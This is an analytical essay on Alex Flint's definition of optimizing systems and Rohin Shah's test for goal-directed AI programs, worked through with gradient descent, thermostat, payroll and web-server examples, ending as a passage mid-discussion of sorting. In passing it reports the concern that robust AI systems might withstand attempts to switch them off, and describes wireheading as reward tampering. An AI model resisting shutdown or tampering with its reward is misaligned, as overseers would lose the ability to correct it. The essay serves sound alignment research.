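# Can a computer program count as a goal-directed AI system when it is placed in a suitable environment?

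## What is an optimizing system?

AI safety researchers call a system goal-directed, roughly, when it keeps pushing the world towards particular outcomes even when something gets in the way. Human beings clearly do this, but computer programs are harder to classify because a program does nothing until somebody runs it, and its effects then depend heavily on what surrounds the machine. In 2020 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested defining a program as a goal-directed AI system if adding it to some environment produces an optimizing system with an interesting target. The clarity of this definition depends on the term "optimizing system", which Shah took from an essay by Alex Flint, another researcher in the field.

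The term also matters outside Shah's proposal, because much of the worry about powerful AI is about strong optimization. Yet no formal definition is generally accepted. *Defining optimization*, by the agent-theory group Dovetail, acknowledges that people in the field mostly feel they know optimization when they see it. Flint's definition has the advantage that anyone can test it on a few lines of code.

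### The definition

In this report, a program is a set of instructions running on some hardware with given inputs and outputs. Its environment is everything the running program interacts with, including machines and people. A state is a complete description of the program and its environment at one moment, including the contents of each memory cell and the positions of any balls in the environment. The configuration space is the set of all states that the program and environment together could be in.

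*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of states from anywhere in a larger set, and that keeps this tendency despite perturbations, which are disturbances from outside while the system is running. The small set is the target set (Flint's term is "target configuration set"), and the larger set is the basin of attraction.

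Flint states this in words, but simple notation makes the parts easier to distinguish. Let S be the configuration space and F the rule that carries each state to the next. The target set T lies inside a much larger basin B, which lies inside S. From every state s in B, the sequence s, F(s), F(F(s)), and so on must end up in T or get arbitrarily close to it. Let P be the set of permitted perturbations. Each p in P changes the state, and p(s) must lie in B whenever s does. The system still reaches or approaches T after any finite number of these perturbations, because the last one leaves it in B.

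A reviewer commenting beneath Flint's essay objects that this makes the clause about perturbations redundant, because the tendency must continue as long as a perturbation leaves the system in the basin. That is strictly right, but the clause is still useful. Anyone who applies the definition has to say which perturbations they have in mind, and a system that counts as optimizing under one list of perturbations may not count under a longer one.

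Flint doesn't specify how much smaller than the basin the target set must be, only that it must be small by comparison. He uses this condition to exclude a bottle cap that merely keeps water where it already is. Another difficulty is that every sealed system eventually decays into uniform gas, so none tends towards its target forever. Flint suggests either assuming a power source outside the system or requiring the tendency only up to some chosen time.

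### The square root of two

Flint's first worked case is a short Python program that finds √2 by gradient descent, a method that takes repeated small steps downhill on a curve. The curve here is the objective (x² − 2)², which is zero where x² equals 2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). The program holds one number, the current estimate, and on each pass round its loop it replaces that number x with

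x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2).

The factor 0.001 is the step size. The loop ends when the slope, ignoring its sign, falls below 10⁻⁸.

Flint starts the estimate at 1. The slope there is −4, so the estimate moves up to 1.004, then to about 1.008, and slowly approaches 1.41421. Flint does not say how fast it converges, but we can calculate this from the update rule. Very near the root, each pass multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.004(3x² − 2), which is 0.984 at x² = 2, so each pass removes 1.6% of the error. At that rate, it takes about 43 passes to halve the error and about 143 to gain a decimal place. The whole run, from 1 to the point where the loop ends, takes roughly 1,300 passes.

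Suppose that someone pauses the program with a debugger when it has nearly finished, overwrites the estimate with 10, and then resumes it. The slope at 10 is 3,920, so the next pass subtracts 3.92 and leaves 6.08. The next three estimates are 5.23, 4.70 and 4.32, and after about 400 passes the estimate is back within a thousandth of √2. The perturbation delays the program and changes every intermediate value, but doesn't prevent the estimate from returning to √2. Flint is interested in this behaviour. In his terms, the target set is the state in which the estimate equals √2, and the permitted perturbations are changes to that one variable.

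He adds that, given time to converge to machine precision, a disturbed run will produce the same output as an undisturbed one, bit for bit. But the stopping rule in the program he prints ends the loop while the estimate is still about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ from the root, on the side it approached from. A run that starts at 1 stops just below √2, and a run whose estimate someone has changed to 10 stops just above it, so the two answers agree to only eight decimal places. This hardly matters for the definition, provided the target set is a tiny interval around the root and not a single point.

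### Where the basin ends

Flint says that the first guess "can be any number whatsoever". It cannot, and the reasons are worth having because they show what a basin looks like in a case simple enough to work out by hand. The update rule is the same as multiplying x by the factor

m = 1 − 0.004(x² − 2).

How the estimate moves depends on the size and sign of m. At x = 0 the product is 0 whatever m is, and the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and reports 0 as its answer. It also stops at once if it starts within about a billionth of 0, because the stopping rule treats a flat hilltop the same as a flat valley floor. From a small negative start, the estimate stays negative and goes to −√2, whose square is also 2. When x² reaches 252, at about 15.87, m falls to zero. Beyond that m is negative, so a single step moves the estimate to the other side of 0. When x² reaches 502, at about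 22.41, m is −1, and in exact arithmetic an estimate that starts there alternates between 22.41 and −22.41 forever. If the estimate starts any further out, each step lands farther from 0 than the last.

| Start | Next estimates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008 | √2 |
| 10 | 6.08, 5.23 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.004, −1.008 | −√2 |
| 0 | none | halts at 0 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42, 13.46, 3.81 | √2 |
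| 23 | −25.48, 40.51, −225.1 | grows until Python halts with an error |

Starting from 23, the program takes only eight passes to produce numbers too large for the machine to represent. The rows for 20 and 22 are odder. A positive start between about 15.87 and 21.0 ends at the negative root, while one just above 21.0 changes sign twice and ends at the positive root. The bands keep alternating and getting narrower up to the rim.

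Mathematicians who study gradient descent for its own sake have found the same limits. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) analyses gradient descent on the curve ¼(x² − 1)². This becomes Flint's problem when x is rescaled by √2 and a learning rate of 0.008 takes the place of Flint's step size. The paper's formula then puts the rim at √502, and the paper also notes that sign does not separate the two basins. *From Stability to Chaos* (Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) had earlier analysed the same cubic rule in another coordinate. It found that starting points outside a fixed interval run off to infinity and that, for small steps, almost all those inside it converge. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) treats the larger problem of finding two factors u and v whose product is a given number. When both factors equal x and the number is 2, its condition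 for convergence reduces to x² < 502. This agreement only checks the arithmetic, because the theorem covers almost all starting pairs, and pairs with equal factors are such a vanishing share that it may not cover them.

The "almost" in these theorems is needed because some isolated starts other than 0 eventually land on 0 and stay there. For example, a start at exactly √252 makes m zero, and the next estimate is 0. Hofmann overlooks these starts when writing that the two minima attract every start inside the rim other than 0.

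So the basin depends on the target. If the target is either root, the basin is everything strictly between −22.41 and 22.41 except 0 and those isolated exceptions. If the target is only √2, the basin runs from just above 0 to about 15.87 and also includes alternate bands farther out on both sides. The square-root program still fits the definition of an optimizing system, but its basin is smaller than Flint said. Flint insists that every basin has a finite extent and an outer rim, and that a system pushed over the rim "dies", meaning that it no longer evolves towards its old target.

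The rim also moves with the step size. Making the step ten times smaller moves the rim out to about 70.7, but the program then needs ten times as many passes. A step that is too large destroys the tendency. If someone uses a debugger to change the step size from 0.001 to 0.15 while the loop is running, then by Hofmann's formulas the roots no longer attract nearby estimates, and the estimate typically ends up alternating endlessly between about 1.03 and 1.61. Changing other variables in the program also has mixed effects. The program calculates the value of the objective on every pass but never uses it, so overwriting that value has no effect. Setting the slope to zero just before the stopping test makes the program halt with its current estimate, whatever that is.

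### Servers, billiard balls, satellites

Most software behaves like those other variables. Flint gives the example of a web server that is partway through answering a request. If someone overwrites a variable that the server's current loop depends on, the server may crash or send back the wrong page, and nothing in it will restore the variable to a suitable value. Flint observes that most code either ignores such a change, because the variable is not in use, or goes wrong because of it.

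The definition also includes some physical systems and excludes others. Balls bouncing around a billiard table are not an optimizing system. They eventually come to rest if left alone, but if someone reaches in and moves one, they come to rest in a different arrangement, so they don't tend toward any small set of arrangements. A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system either. Its path is smooth, and a nudge doesn't send it wildly off course, but it stays in the new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. Its motion is predictable but not robust to disturbance, and the definition requires robustness.

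A ball in a valley counts as an optimizing system because it still ends at the bottom if someone moves it up the slope or pushes it. It only barely qualifies, since it can recover from little beyond changes to its position and speed. A barrier halfway down the slope will stop it, and it will not roll if someone carves it into a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target set and the range of starting positions stay the same, but the system can now overcome more obstacles. A capable robot can lift the ball over the barrier and deal with many other hurdles that gravity alone would not overcome. Flint sees no sharp line between the two cases and places them on a spectrum of increasing robustness.

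His tree is the most instructive example because it is a strong one and contains nothing like a robot. He considers a sealed cube of space, a hundred metres on each side, containing soil, air and one living tree. Whether the tree starts as a seed, a sapling or a half-grown trunk, the contents of the cube evolve towards a state in which the tree has reached its maximum size. There are very many such states, which differ in the arrangement of twigs, but they are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the same atoms. Cutting off a branch changes which of these states the tree reaches but does not stop it from reaching one. Even if the tree is felled at the base, it may sprout a new trunk.

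### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint uses these cases to show three ways in which optimizing systems differ. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb, and how large they can be, before it stops tending towards the target set. A system is always robust to some perturbations and not to others. A self-driving car can cope with being moved to a different point on the road, but not with having the memory that holds its driving code scrambled. Adding the robot to the valley lets the system cope with barriers but also gives it thousands of new weak points, because cutting one wire or flipping one critical bit may disable the robot. Very few changes that small would stop a ball on its own from reaching the bottom of the valley.

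Duality is how far an observer can split the system into a part that steers and a part that is steered. The robot and the ball split cleanly, as do the square-root program's code and its current estimate. In both cases, the system tolerates disturbances to the second part but not to the first. The tree does not split this way, even into its DNA and everything else, a division Flint considers. Every cell holds a copy of the DNA, damage to a few copies hardly alters the tree's growth, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the roots and leaves that feed it. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it is not a component of this tree that makes it grow.

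The last property, retargetability, is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it equally robust. Reversing one sign in the robot's code may be enough to make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley. No comparable change will make a bare ball roll somewhere else. Flint rates the tree "intermediate" because getting leaves of another shape would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once. The square-root program is about as retargetable as a system can be, although Flint does not spell this out. Replacing the 2 with a 3 in the line that calculates the slope makes the program find √3 instead and moves the rim from 22.41 to 22.43.

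In duality and retargetability, this tiny program is much like the robot and very unlike the tree. It is less robust than the robot, because it can handle only changes in one number within fixed limits, while a good robot can get past barriers that its designers never listed. The tree is more robust than either. Flint doubts that any machine that existed when he wrote could gather resources as flexibly as a tree or recover from comparable dismemberment. The three measures do not rise and fall together, so they do not give a direct measure of agency.

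### Attractors

Most of this is familiar from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how states change under a fixed rule. An attractor is a set of states towards which a system tends from a wide variety of starting states, and near which it stays after a slight disturbance. Flint says that his target set is very nearly the same thing. In the square-root program, √2 and −√2 are attractors of the simplest kind, single points. The state 0 is also a fixed point, since an estimate of exactly 0 stays there, but almost no other starting estimate leads to it, and the slightest disturbance sends the estimate towards one of the roots.

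In drawing the connection, Flint mistakenly gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, meaning a loop of states towards which a system settles. A limit cycle has to draw in nearby paths, and an undisturbed orbit does not, which is why he had correctly ruled the satellite out a few pages earlier. A pendulum clock would be a better example, because its mechanism feeds in energy and brings the swing back to its usual width after a knock. Flint also wonders whether the theory covers systems that settle in some dimensions and drift in others, such as a ball that comes to rest at the lowest point of a valley but in any orientation. The reviewer replies that it does, and that this is standard material.

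Attractors are everywhere, so linking optimization to them means counting many dull systems as optimizing systems. *Defining optimization* calls these cases "boring optimization", on the grounds that people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive, and a ball rolling downhill is neither. Dovetail accepts this consequence and treats agents as a special, more interesting class of optimizing systems. However, its researchers define optimizing systems differently from Flint. In Dovetail's *Optimization*, an optimizing system is one that moves up a given ordering of states from worse to better, and it need not arrive at a final set of states. This definition suits goals with no end point, such as travelling ever faster, while Flint's target sets suit the question of whether a system gets back on course after a disturbance.

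### The whole system, and the agents inside it

An older definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, starts from an agent with preferences. It measures the agent's optimization by how unlikely it is that an outcome ranked so high in those preferences would have come about by itself. Flint instead starts from the whole physical system, which may or may not contain an agent. Even for a program, he wants the configuration space to consist of the computer's physical states, not just the possible values of x, and he takes the basin to be all the states in which a working computer is running the code. On this view, the range from −22.41 to 22.41 is only a small part of the basin, the part where everything else about the computer is held fixed.

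His reason is that if we look only at x, we see an inert number being changed by something else, and we are tempted to look for that thing. The search sometimes succeeds, as with the robot, but it fails with the tree, even though optimization is plainly taking place. Flint compares the search to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, which assumes that a single part must be responsible. He prefers to start by asking whether the overall system is an optimizing system, rather than "is this thing an optimizer?" His outlook draws partly on Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work on embedded agency, which catalogues the puzzles that arise when theorists treat an agent as separate from the world that contains it.

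Eric Drexler had argued that most useful AI consists of services that are not agents. Flint adds optimizing systems between Drexler's two categories to make three tiers. The widest tier is AI systems in general, such as a neural network that identifies faces. The network turns an image into an answer in one pass, so there is no continuing process to get back on course. The middle tier is optimizing systems, such as the tree. The narrowest is goal-directed agents, such as a robot whose goal is to move a ball to a particular place.

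The tiers do not nest as neatly as Flint suggests, since a tree is not an AI system. The reviewer asks Flint for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, because the essay gives none. The square-root program seems to be one, if something so small counts as AI. The reviewer's more serious complaint is that Flint distinguishes goal-directed agents from optimizing systems without explaining how they differ. The reviewer proposes that an agent also learns, meaning that it can steer any world in a class towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

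## How does placing a program in an environment make it goal-directed?

Flint's definition classifies whole systems, but people who ask whether an AI is goal-directed are usually asking about only one part, the program. Flint thought that questions about parts often have no answer. In a comment on his essay, Shah proposed testing the program without looking inside it, by adding it to some environment and checking whether the result is an optimizing system.

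### From tasks to "optimizing AI"

Shah first defines a task as an environment together with a target set. He means only interesting tasks, such as building a chair, and not ones like getting the air molecules in a room into one particular arrangement. An object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment turns that environment into an optimizing system for the task's target set. At this stage the object can be anything, including a robot or a person.

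Shah measures an object's performance on a task it solves by how quickly the system reaches the target set and how robust it is to perturbations. The generality of the object's intelligence depends on how many tasks it can solve, how varied they are and how well it performs on them. Shah then defines an "optimizing AI" as a computer program that solves at least one interesting task, and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an optimizing AI whose intelligence is at least as general as that of humans.

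Shah wanted these definitions for an argument about risk. As optimizing AIs become more general, people will apply them to more economically valuable tasks. The programs will also become robust to more perturbations, which may come to include attempts to switch them off. If the target set is not the one people wanted, they may be unable to stop the system from heading towards it. A program that barely manages one narrow task is also an optimizing AI in Shah's sense, but the argument gives no reason to fear such a program because it only covers those that are both very general and very robust.

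### Two labels for one definition

Shah also summarised Flint's essay for an AI alignment newsletter, where he used the term "goal-directed AI system" for what his comment calls an "optimizing AI". Only the comment includes his caveat that accounting programs and video games seem to qualify because of the people who use them.

The condition is the same in both places, but "goal-directed" is a stronger label than "optimizing". *The ground of optimization* reserves "goal-directed agent" for a narrower class than optimizing systems. Shah knew this, as his newsletter summary explains that goal-directed agents require the optimizer to be separate from what it optimizes. By that criterion, "goal-directed" makes some sense here, because anyone who adds a program to an environment has already separated the two.

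### What the definition requires

A program p solves the task made up of an environment E and a target set T if adding p to E produces an optimizing system for T, and E alone is not one. The program is a goal-directed AI system if it solves such a task for some environment and some interesting target set.

The test requires only that there is some environment and some target for which the program succeeds, so the person applying it can choose both after seeing the program. A program that does nothing useful in a thousand environments still passes if it succeeds in one more. To show that a program fails the test, someone would have to rule out every environment.

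The requirement that E must not already reach the target on its own comes from Shah's wording, in which the added program "transforms" the environment into an optimizing system. *The ground of optimization* describes a robot in a valley with a ball. Gravity takes the ball to the bottom with or without the robot, so on a strict reading the robot does not solve the task of getting the ball there, but makes an existing tendency more robust. The robot still passes the test because in other environments, such as a valley with a barrier halfway down the slope, the ball needs the robot to reach the bottom.

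A looser version would also count improvements to a system that already tends towards the target. Flint suggested something like this in his reply to Shah, for an AI that helps a person with something they are already trying to do. He proposed that adding a well-aligned AI should change only how quickly or robustly the system reaches the target set, not the target set itself.

Comparing E with E + p also restricts what the target can be. The environment alone contains no program, so the target has to be a condition that the environment could meet or fail to meet without one. A target room temperature qualifies. The square-root program is less straightforward, because its target is a number in the computer's memory. If the memory cell counts as part of the program, the environment contains nothing for the target to describe. If only the code counts as the program and the cell belongs to the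 environment, the test works, because the cell keeps whatever number someone puts there unless the code is present to move it to √2.

### One thermostat program, several rooms

A thermostat shows how much depends on the environment. The following example is invented, and its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Let C be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius. Each minute the temperature changes to

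0.9C + 0.5, plus 3 if the heater is on.

The room drifts to 5 degrees from any starting temperature if the heater is off, and to 35 if it is permanently on. The program's only rule is to send an "on" signal if the thermometer reads below 20 and an "off" signal otherwise.

Suppose the room starts at 0 degrees. The heater runs continuously, and the room reaches 19.93 degrees after eight minutes and 21.44 after nine. The program then switches the heater off, and a minute later the room is at 19.80. From then on the temperature stays between 18.5 and 21.5, because a room just below 20 warms to just under 21.5 and a room at exactly 20 cools to 18.5. The swings get smaller until the room alternates between about 19.21 and 20.79. The room settles into this pattern from any starting temperature, so it returns to it even if someone opens a window and the temperature drops to 12.

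Without the program, the room would have gone to 5 degrees, so the program changes the outcome. If a comfortable room is an interesting target, this one-line program is a goal-directed AI system by Shah's definition.

Now suppose an electrician reverses the heater's wiring without changing the program, so that the "on" signal turns the heater off and the "off" signal turns it on. When the room is below 20 degrees, the heater stays off and the room cools to 5. When the room is at 20 or above, the heater runs and the room warms to 35. Two rooms that start at 19 and 21 degrees end up 30 degrees apart.

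Other changes to the environment have other effects:

| Environment | Where the same program takes the room |
|---|---|
| Heater wired normally | 18.5 to 21.5 |
| Heater wired in reverse | 5 or 35, depending on the start |
| Normal wiring, thermometer reads in Fahrenheit | 5 |
| Normal wiring, heater adds 1 degree a minute instead of 3 | 15 |
| Hot climate, with a cooler wired in reverse | 18.5 to 21.5 |

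In the last row, the room would drift to 35 degrees by itself, and the cooler removes 3 degrees each minute it runs. Because the "on" signal stops the cooler, the temperatures are exactly the same as with the normally wired heater. So the reversed wiring that fails in the heated room works in the cooled one.

The target therefore belongs to the program and its environment together. The number 20 in the code stands for 20 degrees Celsius only because of the thermometer, and the room approaches that temperature only if the wiring and the heater are suitable. An observer also can't always tell whether a change of target comes from the program or the environment. For example, changing the rule to send "on" at 20 or above and "off" below it has the same effect on the room as reversing the wire.

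The number 20 also illustrates a difficulty that Flint raised in his reply. He imagined a robot that moves a vase to whatever location someone enters in its memory. Strictly speaking, each new location makes the robot a slightly different object, so no single object solves all the tasks. Flint suggested an "agent schema", a function that takes the goal from the task and returns the object to add to the environment. Shah answered that he had imagined tasks that come with their own specification.

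The thermostat's specification could be a dial on the wall that the program reads. The dial is part of the environment, so one program can solve a different task at each setting between 5 and 35 degrees. At 25, for example, it keeps the room between 23 and 26. If the setting were fixed in the code, each temperature would require a new program, and none of these programs would be very general. The measure of generality therefore depends partly on whether the designer puts the setting in the code or in the environment.

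Shah saw another advantage in specifications. He noted that he could lock puppies in cages but would not, so someone who only watched his behaviour could not conclude that he was capable of it. Specifying the task explicitly makes it less likely that a lack of motive will hide an ability.

### The text, the process and the machine

The thermostat depends on its wiring, so it is unclear exactly what Shah's test classifies. A program's text does nothing by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Alan Turing wrote a chess program before there were computers that could run it, and followed the instructions himself. The text could play chess only with Turing carrying out its instructions. If the test classifies texts, whatever carries out the instructions is part of the environment, even when it is a person.

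*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* includes the machine in its definition of an AI: an artificial algorithm, "implemented on some device", that shows an ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations. Like Shah, it judges an AI by what it achieves, not by whether its inner process fits some definition of intelligence. But it requires success in varied situations, while Shah requires it in only one.

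In *The ground of optimization*, Flint says it is incorrect to treat the memory registers that hold a robot's code as the true engine of optimization, separate from the machinery that runs the code. He would therefore be reluctant to count the code alone as the goal-directed system, even when it is running.

For Shah's purpose, it is most useful to define the program as the running instructions with fixed inputs and outputs. Everything those inputs and outputs connect to belongs to the environment. The thermometer and the wire are then outside the thermostat program, which is why its target changes from one room to the next. Someone could instead treat the program, thermometer, wiring and heater as one object, as people do when they buy a heating system. Reversing the wiring would then produce a different object, and the target would be closer to a property of the object itself. The target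 would still depend on the room, because a heater cannot cool a room that the weather keeps at 30 degrees. The larger object is also no longer just a program, so classifying it doesn't answer whether a program can be goal-directed.

The boundary between program and environment becomes a problem when two programs work together. A reader of Shah's comment imagined a large trained model paired with an interface that receives task descriptions and consults the model about what to do. The reader thought the pair would be an optimizing AI but neither part would be one alone. Shah replied that he meant the whole system. Yet his definition doesn't exclude the parts, because an environment can contain another program. If the model is already in the environment, adding the interface creates an optimizing system, and the same is true if the interface is there first and the model is added. Each part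 can therefore meet the definition separately.

### The return of the agent and its environment

Shah particularly liked that Flint's concept does not require separating the agent from its environment, a distinction he called leaky, but his own definition begins by separating a program from its environment.

Demski and Garrabrant explain the trouble with such separations in *Embedded Agency* (2019), using two imaginary characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. Because he is outside the game, he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material and has no well-defined channels for input and output. They argue that the best existing theories of rational agency describe agents like Alexei, while real agents are like Emmy. Shah's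 test treats a program like Alexei, with definite inputs and outputs, although the computer running it is as much a part of the room as the heater.

This matters less for Shah than it might seem, because many of the difficulties in *Embedded Agency* arise when an agent has to reason about itself. One example is an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and looks for proofs about the result of each choice. Demski and Garrabrant show that the agent can prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and so take the $5. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic a false assumption implies anything. A person applying Shah's test does not face this problem, because they can run the program in one room, leave an identical room without it, and compare the temperatures. Shah acknowledged that Flint's definition relies on counterfactuals, meaning claims about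 what would happen if things were different, but an outside observer can often check these.

The more serious problem is deciding how much of a system's goal-directed behavior to attribute to one part. *The ground of optimization* considers a person who is working to make money and could not do so without a liver. Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer, just as he declines to say whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Shah's newsletter summary also uses the liver to show how looking for an optimizer leads to confusing results.

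But his definition of solving a task produces one of those results. Suppose the environment is the economy and a person without a liver, and the target is a high bank balance. Adding a liver turns this environment into an optimizing system for the target, so the liver solves the task. Shah's final definition excludes livers only because they are not computer programs, so it does not exclude the software in a pacemaker, which a patient may need just as badly. Shah's wording does not distinguish the thermostat program, which responds to the temperature in its target, from the liver and the pacemaker, which do not respond to the bank balance.

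### What Shah gains and gives up

Shah considered it an advantage that his framework does not assume the AI contains a search process or an objective. Much of the discussion of AI risk had concerned "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that run their own search, guided by an internal objective that may differ from the one used in training. Shah argued that deep learning needs too much data to reach human performance by training on each task separately, so if it produces AGI, it must do so by first producing an optimizing AI that can solve many tasks. This argument does not settle which task the AI will pursue, and Shah noted that human instructions might be able to retarget it.

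Shah saw a similar advantage in no longer giving a special place to expected utility maximization, in which an agent scores every possible outcome and chooses the action with the highest average score. In his framework, this is only one design that could qualify as an AGI. Wireheading, in which an AI tampers with the record of its own reward, is also no longer special. It is just the peculiar task of making the number in a certain register as high as possible. Shah expected some readers to disagree that this was an improvement.

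Another reader proposed distinguishing mild from extreme optimizers by the size of the target set each one aims for. Shah objected that this assumed a target set built into the AI. For him, a major point of the framework was to describe only the system's observed behaviour. The thermostat example supports his view, since no one could tell from the thermostat's code alone whether the room would end at 5, 20 or 35 degrees.

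However, the framework cannot describe motives. Shah listed as a disadvantage that he could not use it to define intent alignment, the idea that an AI should be trying to do what its operator wants. In his reply, Flint suggested that an intent-aligned AI might be one that achieves the operator's goal in a large set of benign environments but might not do so under unlikely mistakes or conditions. He then conceded that this misses the spirit of the idea, which is about looking inside the AI and understanding its goals, and Shah agreed.

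This loss weakens the case for the newsletter's label. Shah himself wrote that the framework leaves out "motivation", "goals" and "trying", so "goal-directed AI system" is an odd name for what it defines. Dovetail regards trying as what makes agents seem especially dangerous, unlike a ball rolling into a valley. "Optimizing AI" is more accurate, because it is much easier to accept that the thermostat program turns a room into an optimizing system than that the program is trying to keep anyone warm.

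### Goals as predictions about new situations

Shah's 2018 *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* had come closer to the ordinary idea of a goal. It compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, an algorithm that finds the best move by looking ahead through the possible replies. The other looks up the move for each position in a large table. Both programs play identically, but only the minimax program seems to be trying to win.

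Shah distinguishes the two programs by how they respond when the rules change. If getting three in a row now loses the game, the minimax program still plays perfectly, because it uses the rules to choose its moves. The program that follows the table will lose to almost anyone, because the table still lists the old moves. From this, Shah tentatively characterised an agent as goal-directed if there is some goal such that we can predict what the agent will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. This definition must exclude goals such as "follow this particular table", but he admitted that he had no theory of how to do so.

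He also warned that a prediction of this kind may reveal more about the observer than about the agent. People may say that a system pursues a goal only because they do not know how it works. Someone who knows that OpenAI Five, a game-playing system, learned by playing against itself can predict that it will probably cope badly with tactics that never came up in training, which they could not have predicted from the goal of winning.

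In the newsletter, Shah wrote that Flint's definition accounts for generalization by emphasizing robustness. This is partly right, because a perturbation puts the system in a situation it would not otherwise have reached. Both approaches can also describe the danger that an AI will resist being switched off. In the 2018 approach, this resistance was a prediction about a new circumstance, while the 2020 approach treated the attempt to switch the AI off as a perturbation that the system might withstand.

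But the two tests can give different results. A program passes the 2018 test if one goal predicts its behaviour across many new circumstances, while the 2020 test requires only one suitable environment. The table program passes the 2020 test in ordinary tic-tac-toe, where the rules never change and the target is to finish without losing. Its weakness shows only if the perturbations include a change of rules and the target is something like "finish without losing under whatever rules now apply". Shah's measures of performance and generality can then rank the minimax program higher, but both programs still meet the yes-or-no definition.

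The thermostat program is like the table. If the weather turns colder, so that the unheated room would drift to 0 degrees instead of 5, the program still keeps the temperature between 18 and 21. But if an electrician reverses the wire, the program keeps sending "on" while the cold room gets colder. A person operating the switch by hand would soon notice and do the opposite.

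## Which ordinary programs pass the test?

Researchers argued about which programs to exclude long before Shah wrote his definition. In the 1990s they disputed the word "agent", and people who built software agents often had to explain how an agent differed from any other program. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected ten definitions and tested several on a payroll program. One definition, from IBM, required an agent to carry out operations for a user with some degree of independence. Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program could meet it by calling itself on a certain day of the month.

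They wrote their own definition to exclude such programs. They proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and that its actions affect what it senses later. The last condition describes feedback, in which a program's outputs change its later inputs.

A payroll program normally has no feedback, since printing payslips does not change the hours people worked. It also runs once rather than continuously, and then, as Franklin and Graesser put it, "goes into a coma" until something calls it again. They thought one or both of these reasons would exclude most ordinary programs, however broadly anyone defined a suitable environment.

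A program's purpose doesn't determine whether it is an agent. A spell checker that goes through a document when the word processor calls it fails for the same reasons as the payroll program, but one that watches someone type and corrects mistakes as they appear might well be an agent. A thermostat is an agent too. Franklin and Graesser accepted this as a risk of having any definition, and placed the thermostat at the low end of the range with the bacterium. Yet they also claimed that every agent is "goal-oriented", meaning that it does more than respond to its environment. A thermostat only responds to its environment, so this claim contradicts their counting it as an agent.

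### One environment or a particular one

Franklin and Graesser wrote that systems are agents or not "with respect to some environment". For example, a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. They contrasted this with the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which covers anything that can be viewed as sensing and acting on an environment. They took "can be viewed" to mean that one suitable environment is enough. They pointed out that every program is an agent if its environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output.

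Shah's definition also needs only one suitable environment, but there the whole system has to reach a target and return to it after a disturbance. Franklin and Graesser did not require success. A thermostat with its heater wired in reverse still senses the room, acts on it and changes its own next reading, so it remains an agent by their definition even while it drives the room to 35 degrees. It would meet Shah's definition only if the system could reach and return to a target in some other environment.

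The broad definition has kept its appeal. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2009) quotes the 1996 definition and then adopts one almost the same as Russell and Norvig's.

### Payroll runs and web servers

The payroll program is a harder case than it looks. Suppose it multiplies each employee's hours by their hourly rate and writes the results in a ledger. If someone later alters an entry, the entry stays wrong. Now suppose the computer has a scheduler that runs the program every night from the same timesheets. Each run restores the correct amounts, whatever happened to the ledger during the day. The ledger, scheduler and program together form an optimizing system, and the scheduler couldn't restore the amounts without the program. If a correct ledger is an interesting target, the payroll program passes Shah's test.

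The program is still not an agent in the 1996 sense, because it never reads the ledger and overwrites right and wrong entries alike. But a payroll program can read its own earlier output. Suppose it calculates the tax due on the year's earnings so far, subtracts what it has already withheld, and withholds the difference. For someone who earns 3,000 a month and pays 20% tax, it normally withholds 600 a month. In the third month, a typing error makes it withhold 900. In the fourth month, 2,400 is due for the year so far and it has withheld 2,100, so it withholds 300 and the total is right again. This program has feedback, and if a scheduler calls it every month, the remaining objection is that it doesn't run between calls, which is also true of a thermostat that checks the room only once a minute.

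A web server, by contrast, runs continuously. *The ground of optimization* uses it as the example of software that does not recover when someone overwrites a variable in the middle of a request. The server's memory is therefore not a system that optimizes on its own, but Shah's test applies to the environment. Suppose a hundred machines need an update from the server, and each keeps requesting the file until it arrives. With the server present, all hundred end up with the update, even if the network loses some replies or someone deletes the file from a few machines. Without the server, they keep sending requests forever. So the server passes, although most of the persistence is in the machines that send the requests.

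Whether the server is also an agent depends on how the machines requesting the file behave. If they stop sending requests once they have it, the server's replies affect its later input, but if they send the same requests whatever they receive, there is no feedback.

### Sorting a list

A sorting routine is more like the square-root program, because it repeatedly changes the data it reads. But routines that produce the same sorted list can respond very differently to interference.

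Selection sort finds the smallest number in the list and moves it to the front, then finds the smallest of the rest and puts it second, and so on. It never rechecks the part it has finished. Bubble sort, in its simplest form, goes through the whole list comparing neighbours, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and repeats this until a complete pass requires no swaps.

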